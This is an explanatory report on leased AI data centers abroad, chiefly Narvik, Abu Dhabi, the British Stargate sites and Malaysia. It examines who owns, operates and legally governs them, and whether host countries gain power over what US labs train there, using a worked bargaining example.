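# Data Centers Abroad Leased to US Frontier AI Labs, and Who Controls the Training

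## How leased national data centers work and who is involved

Since 2025, governments and national companies in several countries have announced large data centers for artificial intelligence (AI), intended mainly for American AI companies. The best-known projects are in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Norway and Britain. Most of them work as leases. One company constructs the buildings, often buys the chips, and rents out the computing capacity, either to an American cloud company such as Microsoft or directly to an AI lab such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

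Politicians and executives tend to present these sites as national assets. Observers disagree about whether a host country gets any say over what a leading lab trains on chips in places like Abu Dhabi or above the Arctic Circle. Some think control stays with the company that rents the chips and with its home government. Others expect the host to gain leverage over the company, and still others think hosting makes a country more dependent on American technology. Much of this disagreement depends on who owns, rents and runs each part of a site, and these arrangements changed at several sites during 2026.

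### Chips, models and weights

An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation. Most accelerators in these projects are graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's largest AI data centers, defines one as a cluster of nearby buildings that runs accelerators and has a common hardware owner or operator. Companies may use these data centers to experiment on, train or deploy models.

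Training is the computation that produces a model. A program passes text and other data through the model and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, to improve its output. In a later stage called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Frontier training produces a model at or near the level of the best that exist at the time. Inference is running a finished model to answer users.

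A host country has reason to care whether a data center trains models or only runs them. One with the newest accelerators may still be used only for inference, in which case people elsewhere made every decision about the model before it arrived. The weights have to be on the machines in both cases, though, and anyone with a usable copy can run the model.

### What a megawatt figure means

A data center's size is usually measured by its electrical power capacity, in kilowatts, megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), where a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts (The National, 2025).

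A data center's "capacity" can mean either IT power, which is what the computers draw, or facility power, which also includes cooling, lighting and losses. Facility power is typically about 1.3 times IT power, by the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Announcements do not always specify which figure they give. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway*, from July 2025, lists only "230MW of capacity" for a planned site near the Norwegian port of Narvik. If that is facility power, roughly 177 MW would reach the computers.

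The same number of megawatts can support different amounts of computing. Epoch AI's *Methodology* calculates IT power by multiplying the number of chips by the server power each one needs, then by 1.14 to account for networking and other equipment. To compare different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would match their peak speed. It projects 265,000 H100-equivalents for the first 92 MW of IT power at Narvik but only 253,000 for the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi, presumably because it expects newer chips in Norway. Epoch AI bases these estimates on cooling equipment, permits and company statements, and it estimates that four in five of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

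Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of a gigawatt of IT power at about $38 billion. Servers and networks account for $26 billion of that, and land, buildings and utilities make up the rest.

### Who does what at Narvik

Narvik shows how many companies can be involved in a leased data center, from the land to the model. The landlord is Nscale, a young British "neocloud", the industry's term for a company that mainly rents out large clusters of accelerators. Nscale usually owns the land, buildings and chips at its own sites, according to Perrigo (2026) in *Inside the AI Boom's Arctic Outpost*, a TIME report. An Nscale spokesperson told Perrigo that chips would make up 60% to 80% of the cost of the Narvik site.

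Microsoft is the tenant at Narvik. In September 2025 it signed a five-year, $6.2 billion contract for capacity there (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In April 2026 Nscale (2026) announced an expanded deal for more than 30,000 of Nvidia's Rubin processors, with delivery in 2027.

OpenAI is the last in the chain, as the end user. It presented the site in 2025 as its own project, Stargate Norway, but never finalized an agreement with Nscale, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson then said the company would get its Norwegian capacity through Microsoft. Quartz (2026) explained that this made better use of money OpenAI had already promised to Microsoft's cloud division under a $250 billion contract. OpenAI therefore effectively rents from another American company, and Nscale's obligations are to Microsoft.

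Nscale set up a joint venture with Nordkraft, a regional energy group, to manage the Narvik facilities, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV*. Nscale offers some customers "bare-metal" clusters, which SiliconANGLE describes as machines without preinstalled software that customers can set up for their own work. If Microsoft rents on those terms, people from Nscale and Nordkraft keep the machines powered and cool, while Microsoft or its customer decides what to run on them.

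These arrangements are hard to follow from outside. As late as September 2026, *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026), a Norwegian trade press article, still described OpenAI as the customer at Narvik, though it is at best an indirect one. Epoch AI lists Microsoft as the likely user and warns in its methodology that the arrangement between a lab and a cloud company at a given site is often secret.

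### Four meanings of "sovereign"

When Nscale announced the Norwegian project in July 2025, it promised "sovereign AI infrastructure". OpenAI said in its own announcement that it hoped its European projects could "provide sovereign compute capacity". In both plans, the first customer named was an American lab.

The word "sovereignty" appeals to governments. Perrigo reports that Nvidia, OpenAI and Nscale have all urged countries to build data centers to strengthen their sovereignty in AI. A domestic site can keep sensitive data inside the border, and it may give local researchers computing time they could not otherwise get. At Narvik, the partners said they would work to give Norwegian start-ups and scientists priority access. Stargate UK, OpenAI's British project, was to focus particularly on "sovereign workloads" (Nscale, 2025), which are jobs that an organization such as a ministry or hospital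 wants to keep in the country. These benefits are real, but people use "sovereignty" to mean at least four things, and a country can have one of them without the others.

The simplest form of control is territorial, which any host country has by definition. The Narvik buildings are in Norway, they will run on Norwegian hydropower, and Norwegian police can reach the gate.

Ownership is less clear. Nscale has its headquarters in Britain. The Norwegian industrial group Aker led its $1.1 billion funding round in September 2025, with Nvidia, Dell and the Finnish company Nokia also investing. Aker's chief executive, Øyvind Eriksen, called the result "sovereign" but did not say which country's sovereignty he meant. Aker was also originally going to own half of the Narvik site, but Nscale has since absorbed that joint venture. It also matters whether a national company owns the chips or only the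 building, because the chips cost much more. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42, the UAE's national AI company, as the likely owner of the chips in Abu Dhabi.

Operation means running the site day to day, and one company can run the cooling while another runs the software, as at Narvik. A government told that a site will be "locally operated" would benefit from asking whether that refers to the cooling or the software.

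Legal authority is the power of officials to permit, forbid or attach conditions. Norway has designated data centers as critical national infrastructure, but Perrigo found that builders need only local permits, and a recent bill to let the national government block projects failed in parliament. The UAE agreed with the US on who may use a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, which the two countries' presidents unveiled in May 2025. The official account, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), names the Emirati company G42 as the builder and "several US companies" as partners in operation. According to this account, the computing capacity is reserved for American hyperscalers (the very large cloud companies) and approved cloud providers, and both governments are working on the checks that decide who gets access.

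### Three powers over training

"Control over training" includes different powers that different people may hold. The first is the power to direct, which means deciding what the chips produce. A lab's head of research uses it when she orders that the next training run spend half its computing time on programming problems.

Stopping a run takes much less. An engineer at the grid company can stop the training in a data center by opening a breaker at the substation, without the lab's consent. This doesn't give the engineer the model or any influence over what the lab does next. The effect may also be small, because labs save their progress at intervals and can resume from a saved copy if they have spare computing capacity at another site.

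Another power is keeping the weights, which means having a usable copy after the training run ends. If a technician copies the finished files to a disk that the lab cannot access or erase, the technician can run the model on other machines without the lab's consent, even though the lab chose everything about how it behaves.

Some host countries negotiate for a reserved share, a part of the site's capacity set aside for their own government, companies or researchers. They can direct their own training on this share, at the scale it allows, but it gives them none of the three powers over what the tenant trains on the rest of the site.

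### The projects in December 2026

Announced, contracted and running projects are easy to confuse. The Narvik project was announced with OpenAI as a possible customer, and Microsoft later became the contracted one. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker". An offtake agreement is a contract to buy a stated amount of capacity for a stated time, often signed before anyone builds the site. OpenAI was expressing interest in such a contract, whereas Microsoft signed one. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* showed no working capacity in August 2026 and projected 92 MW of IT power by the end of the year. That projection looks optimistic, because Nscale has promised Microsoft's additional Rubin chips for 2027, and Fenstad reports that the contractor Hent, which has signed for three buildings totaling 100 MW, also plans to finish in 2027.

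Epoch AI's 23 November 2026 entry for Abu Dhabi listed no working capacity, with the first 200 MW due in December and the full gigawatt around January 2028. Its newest satellite image was from November 2025, so the December date is an extrapolation from how fast two half-built halls were going up then. The government has been revising the plan for the wider campus since the Iran war, according to sources cited in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

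OpenAI, the customer for Stargate UK, paused the project in April 2026. Microsoft was to be the anchor tenant of the other British project, Nscale's planned site at Loughton, Essex, which the industry directory Baxtel lists at 50 MW. *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (Seglsten, 2026) reports that Microsoft withdrew in October because a lack of power supply had badly delayed the site.

Malaysia is a newer host. W.Media's *Firmus signs OpenAI as anchor while contracted capacity passes 900 MW* (2026) and techpartner.news' *Firmus signs OpenAI as anchor customer, expands into Malaysia* (2026) both report that the Australian company Firmus signed a multi-year agreement in September 2026 to supply OpenAI with dedicated capacity from two Malaysian sites. OpenAI rents this capacity directly from Firmus. The 900 MW in W.Media's headline is Firmus's total contracted capacity across all customers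 and countries, and its only operating sites at the time were in Australia and Singapore.

Another Norwegian site, at Øvrebø in the south, is already operating. The American neocloud CoreWeave owns the chips there and leases the space from Bulk Infrastructure. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* lists OpenAI as the user but labels this "speculative".

| Site | Host country | Landlord | Tenant | End user | Announced capacity | Working capacity | Status |
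|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | UAE | G42 | Unclear; Oracle may buy some of the chips | OpenAI | 1,000 MW, within a planned 5,000 MW campus | 0 MW on 23 November 2026 | Under construction; first 200 MW due December 2026 |
| Narvik | Norway | Nscale | Microsoft | OpenAI, through Microsoft (stated plan) | 230 MW, perhaps 520 MW later | 0 MW in August 2026 | Contracted with Microsoft; under construction |
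| Øvrebø | Norway | Bulk Infrastructure | CoreWeave | OpenAI (speculative) | 42 MW IT power | 42 MW IT power | Running since about July 2025 |
| Stargate UK | Britain | Nscale | OpenAI (planned) | OpenAI (planned) | Up to 8,000 GPUs, later 31,000 | None | Announced; paused April 2026 |
| Loughton | Britain | Nscale | None; Microsoft left in October 2026 | None named | 50 MW | None | Delayed; contract ended |
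| Two Firmus sites | Malaysia | Firmus | OpenAI | OpenAI | Part of Firmus's total of over 900 MW | None in September 2026 | Contracted; under development |

Other countries are building large data centers with no known American lab as tenant. In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain plans more than 6 GW and is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to the business daily Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Two very large sites in the Malaysian state of Johor were already running at 473 MW and 422 MW in November 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you*, which uses Epoch AI's data and lists no user for either site. An American lab could be renting there without the public knowing. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers a little under half of the world's AI computing capacity, so it may well be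 missing some leased sites entirely.

The working capacity in the table is 42 MW, all at Øvrebø. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, alone has 824 MW of IT power by Epoch AI's estimate, and Anthropic uses an Amazon site in Indiana with 1,037 MW.

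## The view that control stays with the tenant and its government

American officials defended the 2025 agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia by arguing that a country can host chips without controlling what they compute. OpenAI and Microsoft say something similar about their own projects. Their combined argument, pieced together from press releases, interviews and policy papers, is that the tenant operates the machines and only the lab knows how to train a frontier model. They also argue that the chips depend on American licenses and support, and that the lab can move its work elsewhere if a host becomes difficult. On this view, the host supplies land, electricity and buildings but gains none of the three powers over training.

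### Who operates the machines

G42 is building the Abu Dhabi campus, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised in the U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement that "American companies will operate the data centers". Lutnick also wrote on X that Washington would authorize advanced data centers abroad only if they worked with operators and cloud providers it had approved, such as Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI, according to The National's *Trump AI diplomacy* (2025). Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who helped lead the negotiations, told the talk show TBPN that American cloud companies would host, run and maintain the "vast majority" of the chips, according to the transcript in Zero Hedge's *David Sacks' Lieutenant Explains The Real Reason Why Trump's AI Deal*.

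Operation matters because a training run starts when someone logs in and submits a job. An engineer at the lab, who may be in San Francisco, does this with credentials that the lab issued, and the lab's software spreads the work over thousands of chips. A technician in the building can replace a failed server but has no account that would let them change the job. In its May 2025 statement on security for foreign projects, OpenAI said that nobody would get access to its models, systems or intellectual property without its direct approval. It also promised to evaluate the risks before deploying each new model, because some models may be too dangerous to run in some locations. OpenAI can therefore keep a model out of a host country.

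The share outside that "vast majority" is still large, though. The agreement allowed the UAE to import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with G42 keeping 20% for its own use, according to *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that strongly favors the deal. G42 would then get 200,000 chips in two years, or about 500,000 H100-equivalents if they were Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each worth roughly two and a half H100s by peak speed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy think tank, estimated that 400,000 over two years would put a Gulf company on track to build frontier-scale data centers.

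These are quotas, and Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* describes the import agreement as preliminary. If G42 does receive its fifth of the chips, it can direct its own training on them, but it would still have no say over what OpenAI trains in the next building. The argument from operation therefore holds only for the tenants' part of the campus.

### Expertise, licenses and the option to leave

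Even if a host got an account on the tenant's machines, it would still lack the training code, the data, the graded tasks for reinforcement learning, and the people who know what to do when a run goes wrong partway through. A lab has no reason to send any of these abroad with the chips. As far as directing the training goes, this is probably the strongest part of the argument.

Expertise does much less to stop someone from keeping the weights, since running a copy takes none of this knowledge. Patel and colleagues point out that the weights of a model that cost billions of dollars to train fit into a few terabytes. Their case for the Gulf deals therefore relies on security. They want operators to isolate customers from one another, store weights in protected hardware and limit how fast data can leave the building. They also call for unannounced inspections and background checks on staff.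 They think the United States can manage the risk if it enforces these measures, but officials made a less conditional claim in public. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said that one would only have to send someone to count the server racks. A count can show that the chips are still there, but it can't show who is using them or what has been copied.

The US government also has control through the supply of chips. Companies need an export license to send advanced accelerators to the Gulf, and the license comes with conditions. The Commerce Department made its approval for G42 contingent on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the Middle East Institute (2026), which urged the department to publish them. The timing suggests that this control is real, because the UAE waited about a year for chips that its own national company was paying for. In January 2026,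 eight months after the campus was unveiled, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that the UAE had only recently received its first license for powerful Nvidia chips, according to Combs (2026), in *UAE partnership will help US win AI race, says Trump adviser*. The Emirati ambassador confirmed the first delivery in May 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

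Chips already delivered also need replacement parts and driver software from Nvidia. Because the planned quota is annual, a host that broke the rules one year would risk losing the next year's shipment.

Finally, the lab can leave. When OpenAI paused Stargate UK, it said it would go ahead once energy costs and regulation allowed. By September 2026 it was considering partnerships in Canada, and George Osborne, who runs its program for foreign governments, praised the energy and land available there (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's head of countries says Canada has the energy and land*). This is decent evidence that a lab can choose among hosts before construction, but weaker evidence that it can leave a finished site, because OpenAI had no chips running at Stargate UK. A lab that left a working one-gigawatt site would need that much spare capacity elsewhere.

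Krishnan answered that the Gulf agreements require at least one megawatt of new US capacity for every megawatt built in the UAE. OpenAI's security statement likewise lists keeping "the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America" among the program's three principles. If both commitments hold, the foreign sites will supplement a larger base in the United States.

### The claim that refusal would favor China

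Besides arguing that it might be safe to put chips abroad, the same officials say they want to do so because countries that are denied American systems would buy Chinese ones. Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East* reports that in May 2025 Sacks warned of "a Huawei Belt and Road", a reference to China's program of building infrastructure in other countries. Two months later he said, "We don't want to create demand for Huawei" (The National (2025)).

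This depends on the idea that the US is competing for market share. Sacks said at Davos in January 2026 that America will have won if the world is using its chips and models in five years. Krishnan also defines winning as market share, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025). Both men compare AI to personal computing, where Microsoft built an ecosystem of software and partners that customers found hard to leave. Krishnan has also pointed to 5G, where Huawei had the early lead, according to TBPN Digest's *Sriram Krishnan (White House AI Adviser) breaks down the US-UAE AI acceleration* (2025).

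The direct evidence is thinner. Chinese technology companies do have a presence in the Gulf. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, says that China has made inroads there, and Robert Mogielnicki of the Arab Gulf States Institute told The National that many Chinese firms have "very compelling offerings". But a campus needs very many accelerators. The administration cited a Huawei offer of chips to Malaysia. Jordan Schneider, the editor of the technology newsletter ChinaTalk, valued that offer at $75 million, about a five-hundredth of what Epoch AI estimates one gigawatt costs.

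Patel and colleagues favored the deal but wrote that Huawei lacked the capacity to sell its Ascend AI chips outside China. Schneider concluded that the Gulf states' real alternative was "no chips". That same week, the Commerce Department had advised companies that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls, which made Huawei a riskier supplier.

So the UAE could not have bought a comparable campus from Huawei in 2025. The premise is more plausible for later years, when China may have chips to spare and a country already committed to Nvidia might not want to switch. It is uncertain how strong that commitment would be. An essay in ChinaTalk argued that developers can often change which model a program uses by editing a few lines of code, though replacing a hall full of accelerators is much harder.

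Sacks offered a different kind of evidence in March 2026, during the Iran war. He said he doubted that Iran would be bombing the UAE's data centers if they were serving China (Combs, 2026, *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*). The attacks may show which side Iran thinks the UAE is on, but Iranian commanders probably don't know who rents a given server.

Even if the premise is right, it supports selling American AI to these countries more than it supports building data centers there, because a ministry in Abu Dhabi can use a model that runs in Texas. The case for local sites also depends on the claim that governments won't accept models hosted in another country.

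### OpenAI for Countries and what hosts get

OpenAI says many governments have asked for "their own Stargates", referring to its American data-center project. In May 2025 it introduced OpenAI for Countries, offering to help partners build data centers, adapt ChatGPT to their languages and public services, and set up national start-up funds (OpenAI, 2025). In return, partner countries would invest in the wider Stargate project, and so in "continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI initially aimed for ten projects.

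The program's stated purpose is to spread "democratic AI", which OpenAI defines as AI that protects long-standing democratic principles, such as free competition and preventing governments from using AI to amass control. Maginative's *OpenAI Launches Global Initiative to Spread 'Democratic AI' Infrastructure* quotes Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, as saying the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI. OpenAI also designed the program to fit the Trump administration's goal of beating China, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025). The first partner was the UAE, a federation of hereditary monarchies, which is hard to reconcile with the program's stated democratic purpose.

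Adapting ChatGPT gives a partner some influence over the product, but OpenAI applies the same "red-line principles" to every deployment. The offer does not give governments a say in what OpenAI trains next.

Supporters would answer that few governments want one. According to TBPN Digest, Krishnan said Gulf demand was mainly for inference, in areas such as health care, education and oil processing. A host that wants to use AI widely may lose little by leaving training to someone else, if it gets enough in exchange.

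Microsoft has published the most detailed account of such an exchange. It plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, including $1.5 billion on a stake in G42. It uses its accelerators there to give Emirati customers access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and it has promised to train a million people there by the end of 2027. Microsoft employs few people in the UAE for that much spending. In November 2025 it had almost 1,000 staff there, nearly 100 of them engineers.

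OpenAI's promises to the UAE are less specific. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* says the country will be the first to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", but doesn't explain how this differs from the access people there already had. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi in November 2026 on energy, investment and public services.

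Some of these benefits don't require a data center. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) focuses on the gap between countries that use AI heavily and those that don't. OpenAI's November 2026 deal with Chile covers training for civil servants and help for start-ups, but it is non-binding and specifies no investment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*). The benefits specific to hosting are construction, rent, some local jobs and perhaps a reserved share of the computing capacity.

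### From "cannot direct" to "has no power"

The arguments from operation and expertise make a good case that a host cannot direct a frontier lab's training, but they don't show that the host has no power over it. This is the view's weakest point. Soon after the Abu Dhabi announcement, the ChinaTalk essay pointed out that the Gulf states could at the very least cut the electricity whenever they liked. The economist Tyler Cowen, who said he would probably have made the deals himself, also asked who would have "plug pulling abilities". A host may benefit from this ability without using it, because a lab that fears an interruption has a reason to keep the host government happy.

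Those who think control stays with the tenant can reply that this power is weak, because the lab could resume its run elsewhere, while the host would be left with idle buildings, no rent and little prospect of another export license. Abu Dhabi would also risk its wider ties with the United States. American forces have bases in the UAE, and Patel and colleagues add that an Emirati state fund owns 82% of GlobalFoundries, which makes chips for the Pentagon. The UAE has also promised to bring its national security rules closer to Washington's, according to a White House statement in The Hill's *Trump walks ‘geopolitical tightrope’ in AI race*.

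The reply is convincing for now, since an outage at the unfinished Abu Dhabi site would not harm OpenAI. It will become less convincing as the site grows, because it assumes that OpenAI could get the computing power elsewhere. The same people defend the Gulf projects by arguing that America is short of electricity. Sacks said at Davos that the campus could take some of the energy burden off the United States, and Patel and colleagues wrote that American data-center grids were reaching their physical limits. If they are right, OpenAI would struggle to replace a gigawatt in Abu Dhabi at short notice. The matching rule would help only if some of the new American capacity stood idle, and a lab short of computing power would already be using it.

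## The view that the host country gains power over the tenant

American critics of the Gulf agreements fear that labs will become dependent on sites there, giving the region's rulers influence over American AI. Some executives in host countries and some researchers who advise governments hope for a similar outcome. The two groups largely agree on how a host would gain influence but disagree about who should have it.

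### American fears about the Gulf

Shortly before President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, compared the planned chip exports with America's old dependence on the region's oil. They wrote that this dependence had distorted US foreign policy for fifty years and led successive presidents to humor dictators. The comparison applies even if nobody seizes a data center, because a president who wanted cheap oil had to keep the producers content, and a lab with much of its computing in one country would similarly need to keep that country's government content. The lab might release a model there early, or relax a rule on surveillance, before any official made a threat.

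Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought competition would make this worse. If one lab expanded with cheap Gulf energy and capital, its rivals would feel pressure to follow, so a single cautious lab could not solve the problem by staying away. They wanted the US government to let American companies build some data centers with G42 but require them to keep their largest operations out of the region. Emirati companies would get only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best.

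In the UAE, very few people would need to agree before the host used its power, because the same small group controls both the landlord and the electricity supply. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the landlord, according to The Straits Times. Officials can also direct the state-owned utilities to put AI projects first, as Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy explain in *The Compute Coalition* (2026), a later Carnegie Endowment paper.

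The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, reported that China hawks in both US parties also feared the Gulf deals would give China a "backdoor" to American chips and data. In *Can Trump's AI diplomacy succeed or is it doomed to fail*, Leber (2025) doubted that any amount of American investment or shared technology would turn the Gulf states away from China, at least for now.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described investors gaining a similar influence. He had argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, but in a 2025 memo he told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, although this would "enrich dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He thought the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying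 at the frontier would be much harder without it. He accepted that such investors would gain "some soft power" over the company, as The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) reports. A government that houses a tenth of a lab's computing can do it more immediate harm than one that owns a small stake, so anyone who accepts Amodei's point about investors should probably accept it about hosts.

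Amodei proposes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a coalition of democracies share chips freely among its members and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. He also objects to treating AI as an instrument of trade policy, which is roughly how Sacks and Krishnan defend the Gulf agreements. The UAE got its chips on different terms. It agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centers, according to The Straits Times.

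### What host countries say they want

G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, wants the UAE to sell AI to the rest of the world. In October 2026, he said the country could become an exporter of intelligence instead of energy, according to The National's *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (2026). He said the planned infrastructure could reach about four billion people. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) cautions that this is an estimate of potential reach, with no published method, and that G42's announcement names no overseas customers. The export ambition is Xiao's own, and the Emirati government has set no target for AI exports. The government's April 2026 goal is domestic, to use AI agents in half of its sectors, services and operations within two years.

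Exporting intelligence in this sense means running inference for foreign customers. If those customers use OpenAI's models, OpenAI still decides how the models behave, and the UAE earns money from computing and electricity. Xiao's plan would make other countries rely on Abu Dhabi, but it doesn't require the UAE to have any say over training.

Outside analysts talk more openly about leverage. Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, said Gulf states were trying to position themselves as indispensable partners, according to Broadband Breakfast. The Strategist's *Trump brings AI, not democracy, to the Middle East* suggests that Gulf states could use their capital and location to change America's standing in the region. The Middle East Institute (2026) describes computing as geopolitical leverage too, but it expects Gulf sites built on American chips to extend American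 influence across three continents.

European governments have mostly offered incentives to attract tenants. Norway and its Nordic neighbors have promised a mix of low-tax energy, faster permits and investment in the grid, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Britain's "AI Growth Zones" come with discounted electricity, and the government hopes they will bring grid connections forward by up to five years. None of these incentives gives the host influence over a model. Australia asks for a little in return, giving priority to projects that serve its national interests, for instance by funding renewable energy.

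Phillips-Robins and colleagues think democracies could get more. They suggest that governments ask for clean energy, grid upgrades or tax commitments in exchange for faster permits and grid connections. Officials can more easily regulate and inspect a company that has sunk capital in their country than one that serves customers from another continent. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also predict that countries where models are trained and run will have "a substantial say" over safety evaluations, permitted uses and the values in the models.

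That prediction would give hosts part of the power to direct training, which conflicts somewhat with the paper's warning that a host does not automatically control the models trained there. Two of its three authors also wrote the 2025 essay against the Gulf deals. Their position is consistent, because they want democracies, but not autocracies, to have this leverage, but it means they cannot deny that the leverage exists in either case.

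### The bargain in numbers

Both camps assume a bargain that either side could end. The more the tenant would lose by leaving, relative to what the host would lose, the more power the host has.

Bargaining theory offers a simple version. Call the tenant's loss T and the host's loss H. By staying together they avoid a total loss of T + H. If they split that benefit equally, each side keeps half of it, so the tenant has to hand over the difference between T and its half. The tenant's concession to the host is therefore worth:

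(T − H) / 2

If the result is negative, the host makes the concession. The formula assumes that both sides know the losses, are equally patient and can put a price on every demand. No real government or lab meets these assumptions exactly.

An invented lab has 10,000 MW of computing capacity and rents 300 MW of it, or 3%, in one host country. Losing that capacity would cost the lab $1 million per megawatt each month, after subtracting the rent it no longer pays. It can find another 300 MW in three months, so T is $900 million. The host would lose $5 million per megawatt in rent, taxes and wasted construction, so H is $1.5 billion. The formula gives minus $300 million, which means the host has more to lose than the lab and the lab can push for a discount.

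Now suppose the lab keeps 3,000 MW there, or 30% of its capacity. No landlord has that much vacant capacity, so the lab must wait for new construction. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large American project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips. That delay raises T to $72 billion. If the host's loss per megawatt stays the same, H is $15 billion and the host can demand concessions worth $28.5 billion. The lab's loss is eighty times larger than before because the site is ten times larger and takes eight times as long to replace.

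The host's loss might rise, though, because few other tenants could fill 3,000 MW and Washington might refuse further export licenses. If these factors raised the loss to $20 million per megawatt, H would be $60 billion and the concession would fall to $6 billion. The result depends heavily on how the United States would respond, which is hard to predict.

The host could take its concession as money, a larger reserved share or early access to a new model. It could also ask the lab to train a model differently, and the lab would agree if it preferred this to the alternatives. A government that can stop a training run could therefore influence how a model is trained, even with no login and no training staff.

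A Biden administration rule would have limited this dependence. *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) reports that the rule would have let trusted American companies place up to 7% of their computing in any one country within a broad group that included the Gulf states. For the invented lab, the limit would be 700 MW. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in 2025. A lab now decides for itself how much computing to concentrate in one country, and each additional building may look like a good deal even as the total becomes hard to replace.

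Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that even a single-digit share of the world's AI computing could give a country or bloc power similar to that of OPEC, the oil producers' group, if it could credibly take that share offline. This doesn't contradict the 3% example, where the host's position is weak, because a country with a small share of the world's computing may still house a large share of one lab's.

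Leasing weakens the host in one respect. The argument about sunk capital assumes that the host wants to influence the company that invested the capital. At Narvik and Abu Dhabi, the landlord probably owns the chips, so much of the capital is the landlord's. If the tenant leaves, the landlord has to find another one, and when the landlord is a national company, its loss is largely the host's loss too. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reports that the full Abu Dhabi campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. Any power plants the country builds for the campus would also add to H.

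### Rival hosts and scarce sites

Labs can make potential hosts compete for them, and a country that bids with a tax break makes its concession before the tenant has signed anything. India has announced a twenty-year tax holiday for data center operators, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues think could save an eligible 100 MW site over half a billion dollars. Labs also have other places to go. In their 2025 essay, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy named Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway as more reliable places than the Gulf to find energy.

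But a country is a real alternative only if it can supply electricity soon. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a major project takes about 22 months in the UAE, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. In their financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American data center about $550 million over its life, whereas doubling its electricity price costs $441 million. A lab in a hurry may therefore put up with expensive power, and perhaps with a demanding government, to open sooner. It can't easily generate its own electricity instead, because GE Vernova, one of the largest makers of gas turbines, has sold out through 2028.

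The same model suggests a limit on what a host can charge. It puts the UAE's advantage over the United States at 3.5% of a site's lifetime value, or roughly $350 million on a $10 billion data center. A lab that could build in either country would pay at most that much extra to build in Abu Dhabi. This estimate leaves out the Iran war. If the war delayed construction by six months and raised building and insurance costs, the UAE would fall 1.7% behind the United States, and 7.8% behind in a prolonged war.

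Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026. The Straits Times reports that Emirati authorities are considering air defenses and underground halls, and will probably spread the later phases of the campus over several sites. These measures may reassure tenants, but the UAE would be spending more to keep its offer attractive than it needed to before the war.

The $350 million limit applies only if the lab can build in the United States instead. Labs may want more capacity than any one country can supply, in which case they need Abu Dhabi as well as Texas. In 2025 Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy called the worries about American energy "overblown" and blamed much of the problem on regulation. A year later, Phillips-Robins and colleagues wrote that the United States could not build the world's AI infrastructure alone. If the later judgment is right, competition among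 hosts protects labs less than the number of possible host countries suggests. It also protects a lab less once the lab has moved in, because a rival host may need two or three years to get a data center working.

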